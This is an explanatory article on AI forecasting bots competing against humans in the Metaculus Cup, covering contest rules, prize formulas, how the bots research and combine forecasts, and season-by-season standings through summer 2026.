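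Metaculus employees, their immediate family and anyone who lives with them can't take part. The ban covers contractors only if their contracts require it, so Pro Forecasters may be able to enter. People in countries under US sanctions, such as Russia and Cuba, can compete for medals but not for money.

People competing against the bots may use AI tools, as long as their final forecasts reflect their own decisions and understanding. A forecaster could ask a chatbot to collect the polls for an election and suggest a probability, then enter that figure if she agreed with it. Pasting in the chatbot's number on every question without thinking about it would break the rule, but Metaculus would have trouble detecting this from her forecasts. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, writes that the best human forecasters already use AI for research and to supplement their own analysis.

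### How bots entered

A bot needs its own account. Metaculus tells new developers to create one from the settings page and copy its access token, a secret code that identifies the bot. The bot's software uses the token to connect to Metaculus's application programming interface (API), which lets programs fetch questions and submit forecasts.

The software also needs the right contest number. Before the first bot tournament in 2024, Metaculus warned developers who had been practising on warm-up questions to change the number in their code, because only forecasts in the tournament's feed would count. Metaculus now has a permanent test area with one question of every type, and offers a template and a walkthrough that takes about 30 minutes.

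Running a bot costs money because AI companies charge for using their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cover these costs for entrants in FutureEval's seasonal bot tournament. Metaculus does not offer this for the Cup, which it lists for bot developers under "practice".

Developers can have both a personal account and a bot account, and in 2024 Metaculus explained how to register both under one email address. A developer could therefore enter the Cup with a personal account and compete against their own bot.

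Metaculus has loosened its limit on the number of bots. In 2024 each person or team could enter only one in the bot tournament. By 2026 the limit was one "prize-eligible" bot per user, according to Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, and Preseen had at least two bots in that season's contest. Such a limit would have little effect in the Cup, where no bot is eligible for a prize. Metaculus had two bots in the Quarterly Cup in early 2025. An organisation that enters several bots in a season has several chances of finishing first.

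### Whether a developer may step in

FutureEval's rules on human involvement are much stricter than the Cup's. The first rule of its bot tournaments is "No human in the loop", and Metaculus explained in 2024 what this means. The developer's own opinion on a question must not influence the bot's forecast. She may start the bot by hand each day, but it has to submit the forecast itself. She also can't adjust the bot in response to its answers to open or upcoming questions.

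Suppose a bot gives a ceasefire a 95% chance of lasting the month, and its developer thinks this is absurd. She can't change the forecast or rewrite the bot's instructions to get a lower one. Once the question has closed, she can study the mistake and improve the bot for later questions.

A bot can use anything generally available to human forecasters, including public forecasts on Metaculus and other sites. It could therefore read a prediction market's price and submit a forecast close to it within the rules.

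FutureEval also makes it possible to check how a bot works. In 2024 a forecast counted only if the bot posted its reasoning in a comment, which Metaculus hid from competitors until the question closed. In 2026 developers still had to share their code or a description of the bot, and let Metaculus inspect the code. To receive a prize, they must also complete a survey about their bots.

Metaculus's general rules contain none of these conditions. They exclude bots from prizes but don't specify how far a developer may interfere with a bot.

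| | Person in the Cup | Bot in the Cup | Bot in FutureEval's main tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the forecast | The person, with AI help if she likes | Software; the general rules set no limit on intervention | Software only |
| Published reasoning | Optional | Not in the general rules | Required with every forecast |
| Code inspection | None | Not in the general rules | Developers must allow it |
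| Prize money | A share of $5,000 | None | A share of $50,000 |

A developer who overruled her bot in the Cup would win no prize money, but a start-up that sells forecasts might value the publicity of a high rank more than a share of $5,000. Nothing suggests that the developers of the leading bots overruled them. Still, the evidence that software alone produced the Cup result depends more on the developers' word than it does in FutureEval.

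### Bots on the leaderboard

The Cup leaderboard ranks people and bots together by points. On 20 August 2026, bots were first, fourth and fifth, and people were second and third. De Neufville counted five bots in the top ten. Preseen-Chestnut was about 40th in July, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Bots have had numbered ranks since at least early 2025, when Metaculus opened a question on whether one of its own bots would finish in the top 100 of the Quarterly Cup. The bots were then ranked 277th and 299th. Pro Forecasters put the chance of a Yes at 0.7%, while bots put it at 81%. The question resolved Yes, and Metaculus concluded that the Pros had given too much weight to the bots' poor start.

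In its review of AI forecasting, Metaculus wrote that one of its bots ranked "33rd of 1130 humans" in the spring 2026 Cup. It is unclear whether this was the bot's actual place on the leaderboard or its place with all the other bots removed. The two would differ, since at least three other bots finished in the top ten that season.

Bots did not always take part in the Cup. When Metaculus launched its first bot tournament in July 2024, it took some of the questions from what it called the "humans-only Quarterly Cup". Metaculus's bots were in the contest by the first quarter of 2025. AFP reported that no AI had won before summer 2026, but bots had probably entered only four or five earlier seasons.

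### What the bots' forecasts affected

The Community Prediction excludes bots by default. If Metaculus makes an exception for a question, the label "Include Bots" appears beside it. In the Cup, the Community Prediction therefore normally included only human forecasts, even on questions that many bots had answered.

Bots can still affect the Community Prediction indirectly. They have to publish their reasoning in FutureEval, and some FutureEval questions also appear on the main site, so a person could read a bot's argument and change her own forecast. Bots could also take the Community Prediction into account once it is public, just as people could.

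It is less clear whether bots count in the average behind people's peer scores. Metaculus defines the score as a comparison with "all the other predictions" on a question, which, taken literally, includes bots' predictions. Metaculus leaves bots out of combined forecasts by default, but an average of scores is a different calculation.

Counting bots in the average would barely change the order of entrants who answered the same questions, because a stronger average lowers everyone's score by a similar amount. But it would change their totals. Suppose 50 people and 10 bots answer every question, and the bots score 10 points better than the people on average. Counting the bots would lower each person's score by about 1.7 points per question, or around 85 points over a 50-question season, while someone who skipped the whole season would still have zero.

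### How Metaculus divides the prize money

Metaculus's standard formula divides the money in proportion to the square of each person's total score:

prize = prize pool × (own total)² ÷ sum of the squared totals of everyone eligible

Metaculus has used this formula since March 2024 for tournaments that don't specify another. People with negative totals get nothing. Prizes are proportional to the square of the total, so someone with 600 points (360,000 when squared) gets four times as much money as someone with 300 (90,000).

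If these two were the only winners and shared the full $5,000, they would get $4,000 and $1,000. If Metaculus divided the money in proportion to points, they would get $3,333 and $1,667. With more people in the field, both prizes would be smaller, but the larger would still be four times the smaller. The following table adds twenty people with 100 points each.

| Total score | Prize if shares followed points | Prize under the squared formula |
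|---|---|---|
| 600 | $1,034 | $2,769 |
| 300 | $517 | $692 |
| 100 (each of 20 people) | $172 | $77 |

Metaculus used the formula in a 2024 bot tournament, where each bot's "take" was the square of its score. The second-place bot scored 3,424 points and won $3,572, while the twelfth-place bot scored half as many points (1,712) and won a quarter as much money ($893).

On the same leaderboard, six accounts, including the one in fourth place, have a rank and a score but only a dash under "take" and "prize". They were probably Metaculus's own bots. Wilson and Bash, writing for Metaculus about a later season, said it excludes its own bots from prize money. The other entrants' prizes add up to the full $30,000, allowing for rounding, so Metaculus divided the whole pool among the eligible entrants.

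If Metaculus treated the Cup's bots the same way, bots that placed high lowered the rank of the people below them but not their prize money. On 20 August, laertes was ahead of benshindel, who had about 621 points, and Hippopotamus_bartholomeus, who had about 588. Had the season ended that day, benshindel would have won the largest prize despite finishing second. He would have received 12% more money than Hippopotamus_bartholomeus for scoring 6% more points.

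Metaculus says that squaring the totals encourages people to forecast early and on every question. A forecaster who answers half the questions can expect about half the points she would have earned by answering all of them, and so about a quarter of the prize money. If prizes were proportional to points, she would get about half the money.

The squared formula also makes gambling a little more attractive, because a good season adds more to a person's prize than an equally bad season takes away. For example, a forecaster who expects to finish on zero, and whose total typically varies by 100 points either way, would win about $38 on average in the field shown in the table, since she gets nothing in bad seasons but something in good ones. If bolder forecasts increased the variation to 120 points, her average prize would rise to about $55, ignoring the points she would lose by exaggerating. Metaculus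 acknowledges that people near zero might win "a tiny bit of money" this way and advises them to ignore it.

Whether bots count in the peer average could also affect the prizes. In the earlier example, counting them lowered everyone's total by about 85 points. Totals of 600 and 300 would fall to 515 and 215, and the better forecaster would then get almost six times as much money as the other instead of four times.

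Metaculus emails winners, asks for tax forms and may pay in gift cards or prepaid cards instead of cash. Winners lose their prize if they don't reply within 180 days, or by an earlier deadline if Metaculus sets one. If Metaculus later corrects a question's resolution, it does not normally change the prizes or the official places.

Bots can win money in other Metaculus contests. FutureEval's three seasonal tournaments and its two-week MiniBench contests together offer about $175,000 a year. Bots can also compete against people for prizes in Market Pulse, a $7,500 finance contest. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that Preseen's bot had recently beaten every human in that contest.

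### The prize for comments

When Metaculus announced the Cup in 2025, it divided the $5,000 into a forecasting prize and a smaller contest for the ten best comments. A person could win for several comments, up to $750 in total. The comments did not have to point to the right outcome. The judging criteria included whether a comment found mistakes in the Community Prediction, made a strong case for a different forecast, or was marked by other users as having changed their minds.

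Metaculus announced both forecasting and commenting winners for summer 2025. Nobody reached the $750 cap on comment prizes, according to Metaculus' *Will a participant reach the $750 comment prize cap*, a question with 169 forecasters that resolved No. One of the arguments users listed under the question describes the cap as "50%". If that means half of the comment prize money, the comment pool was $1,500 and forecasters shared the other $3,500. Two forecasters with 600 and 300 points would then have received $2,800 and $700, if nobody else had a positive score.

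Metaculus may have dropped the comment prize by summer 2026. Its introduction to the following season mentions $5,000 in prizes and a guest forecaster but does not mention comments. In that case, the full $5,000 would have gone to forecasters.

### The community against Dylan Matthews

Dylan Matthews, the summer season's guest forecaster, competed against the Community Prediction. It combines the judgment of many other forecasters, and Metaculus scores it as if it were an entrant.

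That is difficult for one person to win. At its usual average of 14.8 peer points per question, the Community Prediction would score about 740 points over a fifty-question season. The leading bot had 661 on 20 August, before the season ended. The Community Prediction also stays up to date as long as enough people keep forecasting, while a guest has to find time to revise every forecast.

Metaculus had a question about the contest, and 67 people had forecast on it by June. Users discussing Matthews's chances there noted that he had tournament experience but had never played in the Cup. One argued that his average peer score put him within range of the Community Prediction, and another pointed out that "Nathan", apparently the previous guest, had won in the spring.

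It is not clear whether Matthews or the community won, or whether the summer contest carried a bonus. For the fall contest, Metaculus has promised to raise the prize pool by half, to $7,500, if the community beats Kiko Llaneras. But this bonus gives each forecaster little reason to try harder, because one forecast hardly changes the median of dozens.

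## How the bots made their forecasts

Most forecasting bots follow roughly the same steps. The scaffold reads the question and searches for evidence and base rates. A language model then reasons about this information and estimates a probability, usually several times. The scaffold combines these estimates, submits the result and may update it later.

Most of the evidence about which steps matter comes from FutureEval, where Metaculus surveys bot makers and experiments with its own bots. Some of the Cup's leading bots also compete there, but FutureEval doesn't normally require bots to update their forecasts, so it provides little evidence about that last step.

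### Reading the question

The scaffold gives the language model the question's title, background, resolution criteria and fine print. Metaculus's own bots also give it the date and a statement that the criteria have not yet been met.

That statement helps prevent a common mistake. According to Metaculus, bot makers report that their bots sometimes mistake an open question for a settled one and submit a forecast close to 0% or 100%. Suppose the question is whether a bill will become law by the end of September, and the bot's search finds an article about one chamber passing it. A bot that mistakes this for the final step might forecast 99%, and would lose hundreds of points if the other chamber voted the bill down.

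Bots can also get the units wrong. If a question asks for thousands of barrels and the bot answers in millions, its whole curve is in the wrong place. Jan Flatley-Feldman, who built the open-source bot nostreambot, lost 80 points on one question because of a units error.

### Searching for evidence

A language model's training data ends at a fixed date, so a bot needs a way to find more recent news. In one experiment that Metaculus cites, removing search from a forecasting system made its Brier score 3.6 times as high (lower scores are better).

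The simplest bots search once and pass a summary to the model. More elaborate ones use agentic search, in which the model looks at the first results and chooses what to search for next. Mantic gives an example in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in March 2026. To forecast whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, its search agents would look for news of a military build-up in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and information about Venezuela's economy.

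Astral Codex Ten tested a bot from the start-up FutureSearch by asking whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the bot had read 16 websites and started three subagents, additional AI workers that each take part of the task. After five minutes it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. The run cost $8. Preseen's bot answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. Their agreement is reassuring, but the forecasts can't be checked until 2040.

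Bots can also use sources that few people would bother with. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, says that for one recent Cup question its agent interpreted election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He estimates that a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week.

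Bots still cannot read some pages that people can read easily. De Neufville names JavaScript, the code that many sites use to build a page in the reader's browser, as a particular obstacle. The problem is most serious when the unreadable page is the one that will decide the question. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, gets around this by taking screenshots of the pages linked in the resolution criteria and having GPT-5 interpret them, according to its developer.

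### Base rates and reasoning

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar past cases. If 6 of the last 10 ceasefires in a region collapsed within three months, 60% is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that the next one will too. The forecaster then adjusts that estimate for whatever is different this time.

De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is that it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies, while people often rely on judgment because a proper analysis would take too long. He still considers AI's judgment generally worse than people's, but he now thinks judgment matters less in forecasting than he once believed.

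Base rates are less useful when events have no close precedent. Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, according to Alexander. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open math problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. A shared mistake like this only slightly lowers a bot's score in the Cup, because peer scores compare the bot with people who made the same mistake.

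Before its own bots give a probability, Metaculus prompts them to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that leads to No and a scenario that leads to Yes. It also advises them to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This suits Metaculus's questions, about two-thirds of which resolve No.

Mantic has its model describe several scenarios mathematically. For a question about whether an event will happen before a deadline, the model gives each scenario a weight and a curve for when the event would occur. The forecast is the weighted sum:

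P(event before the deadline) = w₁ × F₁ + w₂ × F₂ + …

Here w is the weight of a scenario and F is the chance, in that scenario, that the event happens in time. Suppose 60 days remain until the deadline for an attack. The model gives a weight of 25% to a scenario in which an attack is imminent, with an average wait of 30 days. It gives the other 75% to a scenario in which the standoff continues, with an average wait of 1,000 days. If the daily chance of an attack stays constant within each scenario, F is 86% in the first and 6% in the second, so the forecast is about 26%.

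The same curves also show how the forecast should change if nothing happens. After 30 days without an attack, the first scenario looks much less likely, and the chance of an attack in the remaining 30 days is only about 10%, so a bot's forecast left at 26% would be much too high.

More reasoning seems to improve the bots' forecasts. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model was set to do before answering, and the bot with the higher setting won every time. If the setting made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, but the pairs were not fully independent because they all answered the same questions. With GPT-5.1, the higher setting raised the average score from 4.6 to 11.3 points per question.

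De Neufville lists three weaknesses that he expects to be harder to fix than unreadable web pages. AI forecasters sometimes apply probability incorrectly, are too confident in their reasoning, or miss connections that other forecasters would make. He adds that people have the same problems.

### Combining and adjusting forecasts

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so most bots ask it several times and combine the results. Suppose five runs produce 12%, 14%, 15%, 18% and 97%, and the model gave 97% because it misread an article. The mistake raises the average to 31% but barely changes the median, which is 15%.

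Taking the median doesn't help if all five runs rely on the same misleading article, or if the model has a bias that affects every run. Some developers therefore mix models that tend to make different mistakes. In Mantic's tests, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that combining them added little. xAI's Grok 4 was about as accurate, but its forecasts differed from theirs more often, which made it the hardest model to replace in the mix. Flatley-Feldman added Grok to nostreambot for the same reason.

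The other forecasts being combined also have to be good. When Metaculus combined the forecasts of separate bots in spring 2026, teams of two to ten did somewhat better than the top bot alone, and larger teams did worse. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by about 12 points per question, according to Wilson, far more than the team of ten did.

Some scaffolds then adjust the combined figure. One method, Platt scaling, corrects a bot that is regularly too confident or too cautious:

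ln(p′ ÷ (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The bot's original forecast is p and the corrected one is p′. The developer chooses a and b to fit the bot's past results. With a = 0 and b = 0.8, a forecast of 95% becomes 91%. Metaculus tested this correction on bot forecasts from the first half of 2025. The correction improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Both gains were small but statistically significant.

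A cruder method is a cap that keeps the bot's forecasts between, say, 5% and 95%. For a 99% forecast, the cap lowers the score by about 4 points if the event happens and raises it by 161 if it doesn't. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about 1 in 40 of the bot's 99% forecasts turn out wrong, which is plausible for a bot that sometimes mistakes open questions for settled ones.

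### Submitting and updating

A forecast earns no points unless it reaches Metaculus. In spring 2026 Metaculus's own bots answered an average of 307 of the 327 questions, missing the others because of problems such as outages at AI providers and badly formatted answers. Flatley-Feldman estimates that nostreambot lost about 150 points by missing ten questions.

Those questions were open for only an hour and a half. In the Cup, a bot that fails in the morning can try again in the afternoon and lose only a little coverage.

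Updating matters far more in the Cup, and it can be expensive. Prize winners in the top 15 of the fall 2025 bot tournament spent about $1.40 per question. At that rate, a bot that made a new forecast every day on 50 Cup questions, each open for 30 days, would spend $2,100 over the season. At FutureSearch's price of $8 per forecast, it would spend $12,000. A developer can save money by running a full forecast only when a cheaper program finds relevant news, but if that program misses an article, the bot keeps its old forecast.

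Another easy way to stay current is to follow prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI anchored to markets will overreact to news whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in making this argument, but people who copy the Community Prediction have the same problem.

### Metaculus's simple bots

Metaculus's own bots provide a baseline for the more elaborate ones. They use nearly the same short prompt as in 2024, usually search only once, and don't check their work. One of them won the bot tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second the next quarter. But the best standard version placed 14th in fall 2025 and 18th in spring 2026.

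More elaborate scaffolds explain part of this decline. In fall 2025 the top five bots with such scaffolds beat Metaculus's simple versions by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus derived its nine-month estimate by comparing this gap with the underlying models' improvement of about 0.9 points a month. In November 2026 Alexander estimated that specialised forecasters were about six months ahead of ordinary models.

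Newer models probably also contributed to the spring 2026 gap. Metaculus left its bots unchanged all season, while other developers could switch models at any time. Metaculus's best bot used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered its survey used GPT-5.4. None of Metaculus's leading entries was a simple bot with GPT-5.4, so the results can't separate the benefit of the scaffold from that of the model.

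### What bot makers reported

Metaculus surveys bot makers after each FutureEval season. It reports that 39 developers answered the fall 2025 survey, 29 of whom had won prizes. The spring 2026 survey had 58 responses. To look for links between design and performance, Metaculus used the 42 responses from developers whose bots had answered at least 100 scored questions, or slightly fewer for survey items that some developers skipped.

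The choice of model seemed to matter most to a bot's score. In fall 2025, 34 of the 39 developers used a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Among 40 bots in spring 2026, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast was the feature most closely linked to a high score, with a correlation of +0.42 on a scale from −1 to +1. Using one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models had almost no correlation with score.

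The choice of search provider made little difference. Bots that used AskNews did about as well as those that didn't (+0.06), and the figures for Perplexity (−0.11) and Exa (−0.20) were also weak. Metaculus tested this more directly by running eleven bots on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements. Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.5 points per question and AskNews 3.2, far too close to tell which was better.

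The survey found no benefit from combining forecasts. Among 41 bots, the correlation with performance was −0.19 for combining several forecasts and −0.10 for mixing different models. This is weak evidence against the practice, since 86% of the fall prize winners combined forecasts and the few bots that didn't may differ in other ways. Metaculus still recommends combining three to seven varied forecasts, citing outside research and its own surveys.

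Several promising findings from fall 2025 did not hold up in the spring:

| Design choice | Correlation with score, fall 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More research sources | +0.42 (39 developers) | +0.19 (42 bots) |
| Calculating base rates rigorously | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 (41 bots) |
| Capping forecasts | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 (41 bots) |
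| More hours of development | +0.08 (all respondents) | +0.32 (41 bots) |

The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the surveys covered different groups and the spring analysis used average scores per question. But the changes are large enough to suggest that many of the original figures were due to luck.

The spring analysis tested 33 features on a small number of bots. Even if no feature mattered, one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance by chance. Four passed: using GPT-5.4, checking similar questions or markets (+0.34), collecting text directly from web pages (+0.33) and spending more time on development. None remained significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests, and Metaculus describes the analysis as a source of hypotheses.

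The sample is also skewed towards successful bots, because prize winners have to complete the survey and other developers don't.

Metaculus learned more from experiments that changed one thing at a time. In one, it adjusted a prompt for GPT-4.1 until the bot's forecasts came closer to the Community Prediction. On about 350 new questions in fall 2025, the bot averaged 2.8 points with the adjusted prompt and 4.7 with the original, so adjusting the prompt to bring its forecasts closer to the crowd's apparently did not make it better at forecasting.

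### The leading bots

Bot makers near the top of the Cup disclose less about their methods than many lower-ranked ones. Anyone can download the code for the lower-ranked nostreambot, for example, but most of the leading bots are commercial products.

| Bot | Maker | Models used in summer 2026 | Who describes the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| laertes | Unknown | Unknown | No known description |
| cassi | Cassi AI | Several, not named | The organisers of ForecastBench |
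| manticAI | Mantic | Not disclosed | Mantic |
| Preseen-Chestnut | Preseen | Not disclosed | An investor, and a forecaster who works with the company |

Mantic, a British start-up led by Toby Shevlane, has published the most about its technology. In the March post, it said that it achieved its 2025 Cup results with off-the-shelf language models and its own system for doing research and turning the model's reasoning into a probability. It had not fine-tuned the models (trained them further) for forecasting.

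The post also described how Mantic fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Mantic trained it on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, rewarding it for putting more probability on what happened. On a test set of older Metaculus questions, its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, the model gained only 3 points from training.

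Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), published on 24 November, describes how Mantic later trained one agent to do both the research and the forecasting, starting from Inkling 2 Small, one of Thinking Machines Lab's own models. About 848,000 numerical questions had resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026, but only about 3,900 remained after Mantic removed duplicates, sports, weather, cryptocurrency prices and trivial questions. These were far too few to train the agent, so Mantic had language models write 45,000 new ones from the news.

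Training on past events works only if the agent can't look up the answer. Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the answer is no substitute, according to research Metaculus cites. Mantic built search tools that return only what was available on the date of the forecast, including a copy of Wikipedia's complete revision history. Mantic says the training run would have taken about nine years if the agent had depended on outside data services.

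Luck is another difficulty, because each question has only one outcome. In a simulation by Mantic, an overconfident forecast beat a perfectly calibrated one 60% of the time, even though the calibrated forecast had a much better average score. A model rewarded only for individual outcomes could easily learn to be overconfident. To reduce this problem, Mantic also rewards the agent for forecasts that would score well if a group of frontier models were right, but the agent may then learn those models' mistakes.

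Mantic reports that, in its own test on 200 numerical questions, the finished agent was about as accurate as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at a medium reasoning setting and 15 times cheaper per forecast. If this is right, frequent updates would become much more affordable.

This agent did not compete in the summer Cup. Inkling 2 Small has a knowledge cutoff of 15 September 2026, after the season ended, so the model can't have existed during the season. Mantic says that its system was one of two that finished the season ahead of every human, but doesn't say in the post which models the system used or whether any of them had been fine-tuned by Mantic.

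Veniamin Veselovsky and Theo Summer founded Preseen. Veselovsky studied language models as a PhD student at Princeton before leaving to work on start-ups, according to his profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator. Summer built an earlier forecasting tool on one of OpenAI's GPT models but abandoned it because the model made too many mathematical errors. He tried again in 2025, won the fall bot tournament and quit his job as a programmer.

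*Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) is the source of that history and contains the fullest account of how Preseen's bot works. Agarwal led Preseen's seed round, its first stage of outside investment, so he has a financial interest in the company's reputation. He writes that several agents study primary records separately, to make shared mistakes less likely, and that the system then reconciles their estimates. The system takes about fifteen minutes to produce a probability and then keeps updating it.

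According to Agarwal, Preseen also collects data that an ordinary news search would miss, such as satellite images, government purchasing records, diplomatic flights and enrolments at international schools. He says Preseen detected unusual Russian flight activity in December 2025, before any report of it was published. He doesn't say what the flights were or whether the information improved a forecast. Outsiders can check Preseen's tournament scores but not how much this data contributed to them.

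Bright Line Watch publishes forecasts from Preseen, Mantic and FutureSearch with each system's written explanation. Readers can judge whether the argument is sensible, but a language model's explanation does not necessarily show how it arrived at its forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, has the best description of cassi. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for them, and keeps the relevant and recent results. Several models then make forecasts, and another language model analyses their reasoning and writes the final forecast. The institute runs ForecastBench and has no evident stake in Cassi AI, but it presumably relied on the company for these details. The description is of Cassi AI's ForecastBench entry, which may differ from the version in the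 Cup.

The models and sources laertes used, and how often it updated its forecasts, are unknown. De Neufville's leaderboard marks it as a bot but doesn't name its maker, and Astral Codex Ten mentions only that it was in the top ten in both spring and summer.

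## How the summer 2026 season ended, and the seasons before it

Mantic reported in its November post for Thinking Machines Lab that its AI system and one other finished the summer 2026 season ahead of all the human entrants, who numbered more than 600. It did not name the other system, say which of the two won or give any scores.

### What is known of the final standings

One account, Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), says Mantic came first in a field of 676, on about 60 questions. Eclibra is a Russian-language website that labels the article's author as an AI agent. The headline calls all 676 entrants superforecasters, a term for people with exceptional forecasting records, but the article says only that the field included some professionals. The figure of 676 is consistent with Mantic's own "600+", but the claim that Mantic came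 first needs a better source.

Mantic has an interest in publicising the result. Thinking Machines Lab may have one too, since Eclibra lists it among the investors in a $25 million funding round that Mantic announced on 18 September. But AFP also reported that AI systems took the first two places, so Mantic is not the only source for that claim.

The names and points in the rest of the final top ten are unclear. If exactly two AI systems beat all the humans, the best human came third. Bots can't win money in the Cup, so that person presumably received the largest prize.

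### From July to the end of the season

At the start of July, the top ten included the forecasters benshindel and MarcosO and the bots manticAI and laertes, according to Astral Codex Ten. Forecasters on Metaculus reportedly gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the season.

That is close to what a crude base rate would suggest. Bots had probably taken part in four or five earlier seasons and had won none of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

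chance of a win = (past wins + 1) ÷ (past seasons + 2)

This gives 17% for four seasons and 14% for five. The rule doesn't account for how close the bots had come, and they had been getting closer every season. A forecaster who considered that trend could reasonably have given a probability well above 15%.

In the same month, Alexander wrote that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. The 15% forecast may be consistent with that, because five seasons of the Cup were due to start between summer 2026 and the end of 2027. If a bot had an independent 15% chance of winning each season, the chance of at least one win would be 56%.

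An event with a 15% chance happens about one time in seven, so the result doesn't show that the forecast was bad. But it was at least the second time that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated the bots in this contest. In early 2025, the Pros thought it almost impossible for a Metaculus bot to reach the top 100, and one did.

By 20 August a bot was in the lead, as the leaderboard that de Neufville published shows:

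| Place | Entrant | Person or bot | Points | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 660.6 | – |
| 2 | benshindel | Person | 620.6 | 40.0 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Person | 587.6 | 73.0 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 556.7 | 103.9 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533.0 | 127.6 |

On that day manticAI was 88 points behind benshindel and 55 behind Hippopotamus_bartholomeus. It finished ahead of every human, so it must have overtaken both in the last weeks.

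That is quite possible, because a question doesn't affect the leaderboard until it resolves, and some Cup questions stay open until the end of the season. Suppose three questions resolved in the last few days, and manticAI had given the actual outcome 90% on each of them from the start while benshindel had given it 67%. manticAI would have gained about 89 points on benshindel. It could also have gained about 92 points on him from a single question, if he had put 90% on an event that didn't happen and manticAI had put 75% on it.

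A bot that updated every day may also have gained from the Nos that tend to come late in a season.

Because the order could still change this much, the August table isn't enough to identify the other system that beat the humans. Laertes had the best chance, since it was already in front. But it led benshindel by only 40 points, and cassi was only 64 points behind benshindel, a smaller gap than the one manticAI closed.

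### The best bots, season by season

Bots climbed from 25th place to first in about a year and a half.

| Season | Best-placed bot | Its place | Place of Metaculus's own bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | A Metaculus bot using OpenAI's o1 | 25th | 25th |
| Summer 2025 | Mantic | 8th | 37th of 551 |
| Fall 2025 | Mantic | 4th | 23rd of 539 |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen | 3rd | 33rd of 1,130 |
| Summer 2026 | Mantic and one other system | 1st and 2nd | Unclear |

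News of the 25th-place finish came out in June 2025. The result is probably from the last Quarterly Cup, because the first season of the Metaculus Cup ran until September. If so, it was a large recovery, since two of Metaculus's bots had ranked 277th and 299th earlier in that contest.

Mantic finished eighth in summer 2025, the first time a bot had placed in the top ten. Ben Wilson of Metaculus urged caution at the time, pointing out that the season had only about 60 questions and that most entrants were amateurs, some of whom had answered just a handful. In the fall season, which ended in January 2026, Mantic finished ahead of more than 99% of the field. Preseen came third in the spring, behind two people.

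Percentages like these make the bots' early results look better than they were. In each of the three seasons from summer 2025 to spring 2026, Metaculus's own bot had the same rank among all entrants as among those who forecast on more than 75% of the questions. It was 37th of 551 and also 37th of 51, for example. So nobody who finished above it was a casual entrant, and the higher-placed bots were competing with the regulars too:

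| Result | Position in the whole field | Position among regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Mantic, 8th in summer 2025 | Top 1.5% | Top 16% |
| Mantic, 4th in fall 2025 | Top 0.7% | Top 10% |
| Preseen, 3rd in spring 2026 | Top 0.3% | Top 6% |

The bots improved on both measures, but the whole-field figure for spring 2026 is largely due to the many occasional forecasters who joined that season. If Eclibra's figure of 676 is right, the field shrank by 40% in the summer.

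Metaculus's simple bots did not rise in the rankings as other bots did. One of them was the top bot in early 2025, in 25th place, and over the next three seasons their best places were 37th, 23rd and 33rd. Other bots now rank ahead of them, and on 20 August five of the top ten were bots. No bot had been in the top ten before summer 2025.

A bot can evidently move ten places in the middle of the table from one season to the next without any change in its underlying technology. In both summer and fall 2025, Metaculus entered a simple bot called metac-gemini-2-5-pro+asknews, which combined Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with news from AskNews. It rose from 37th to 23rd. In the spring, Metaculus's best-placed bot used a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and came 33rd.

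FutureEval's comparisons with the Pros are a useful check on the trend. Wilson gives the results for six seasons:

| Season | Bot team's average score per question against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that when the bots gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, the Pros typically gave it about 61%. At −0.26, the two probabilities are practically the same. The bots made nearly all of this progress between mid-2025 and spring 2026, when the best bot in the Cup rose from 25th to third.

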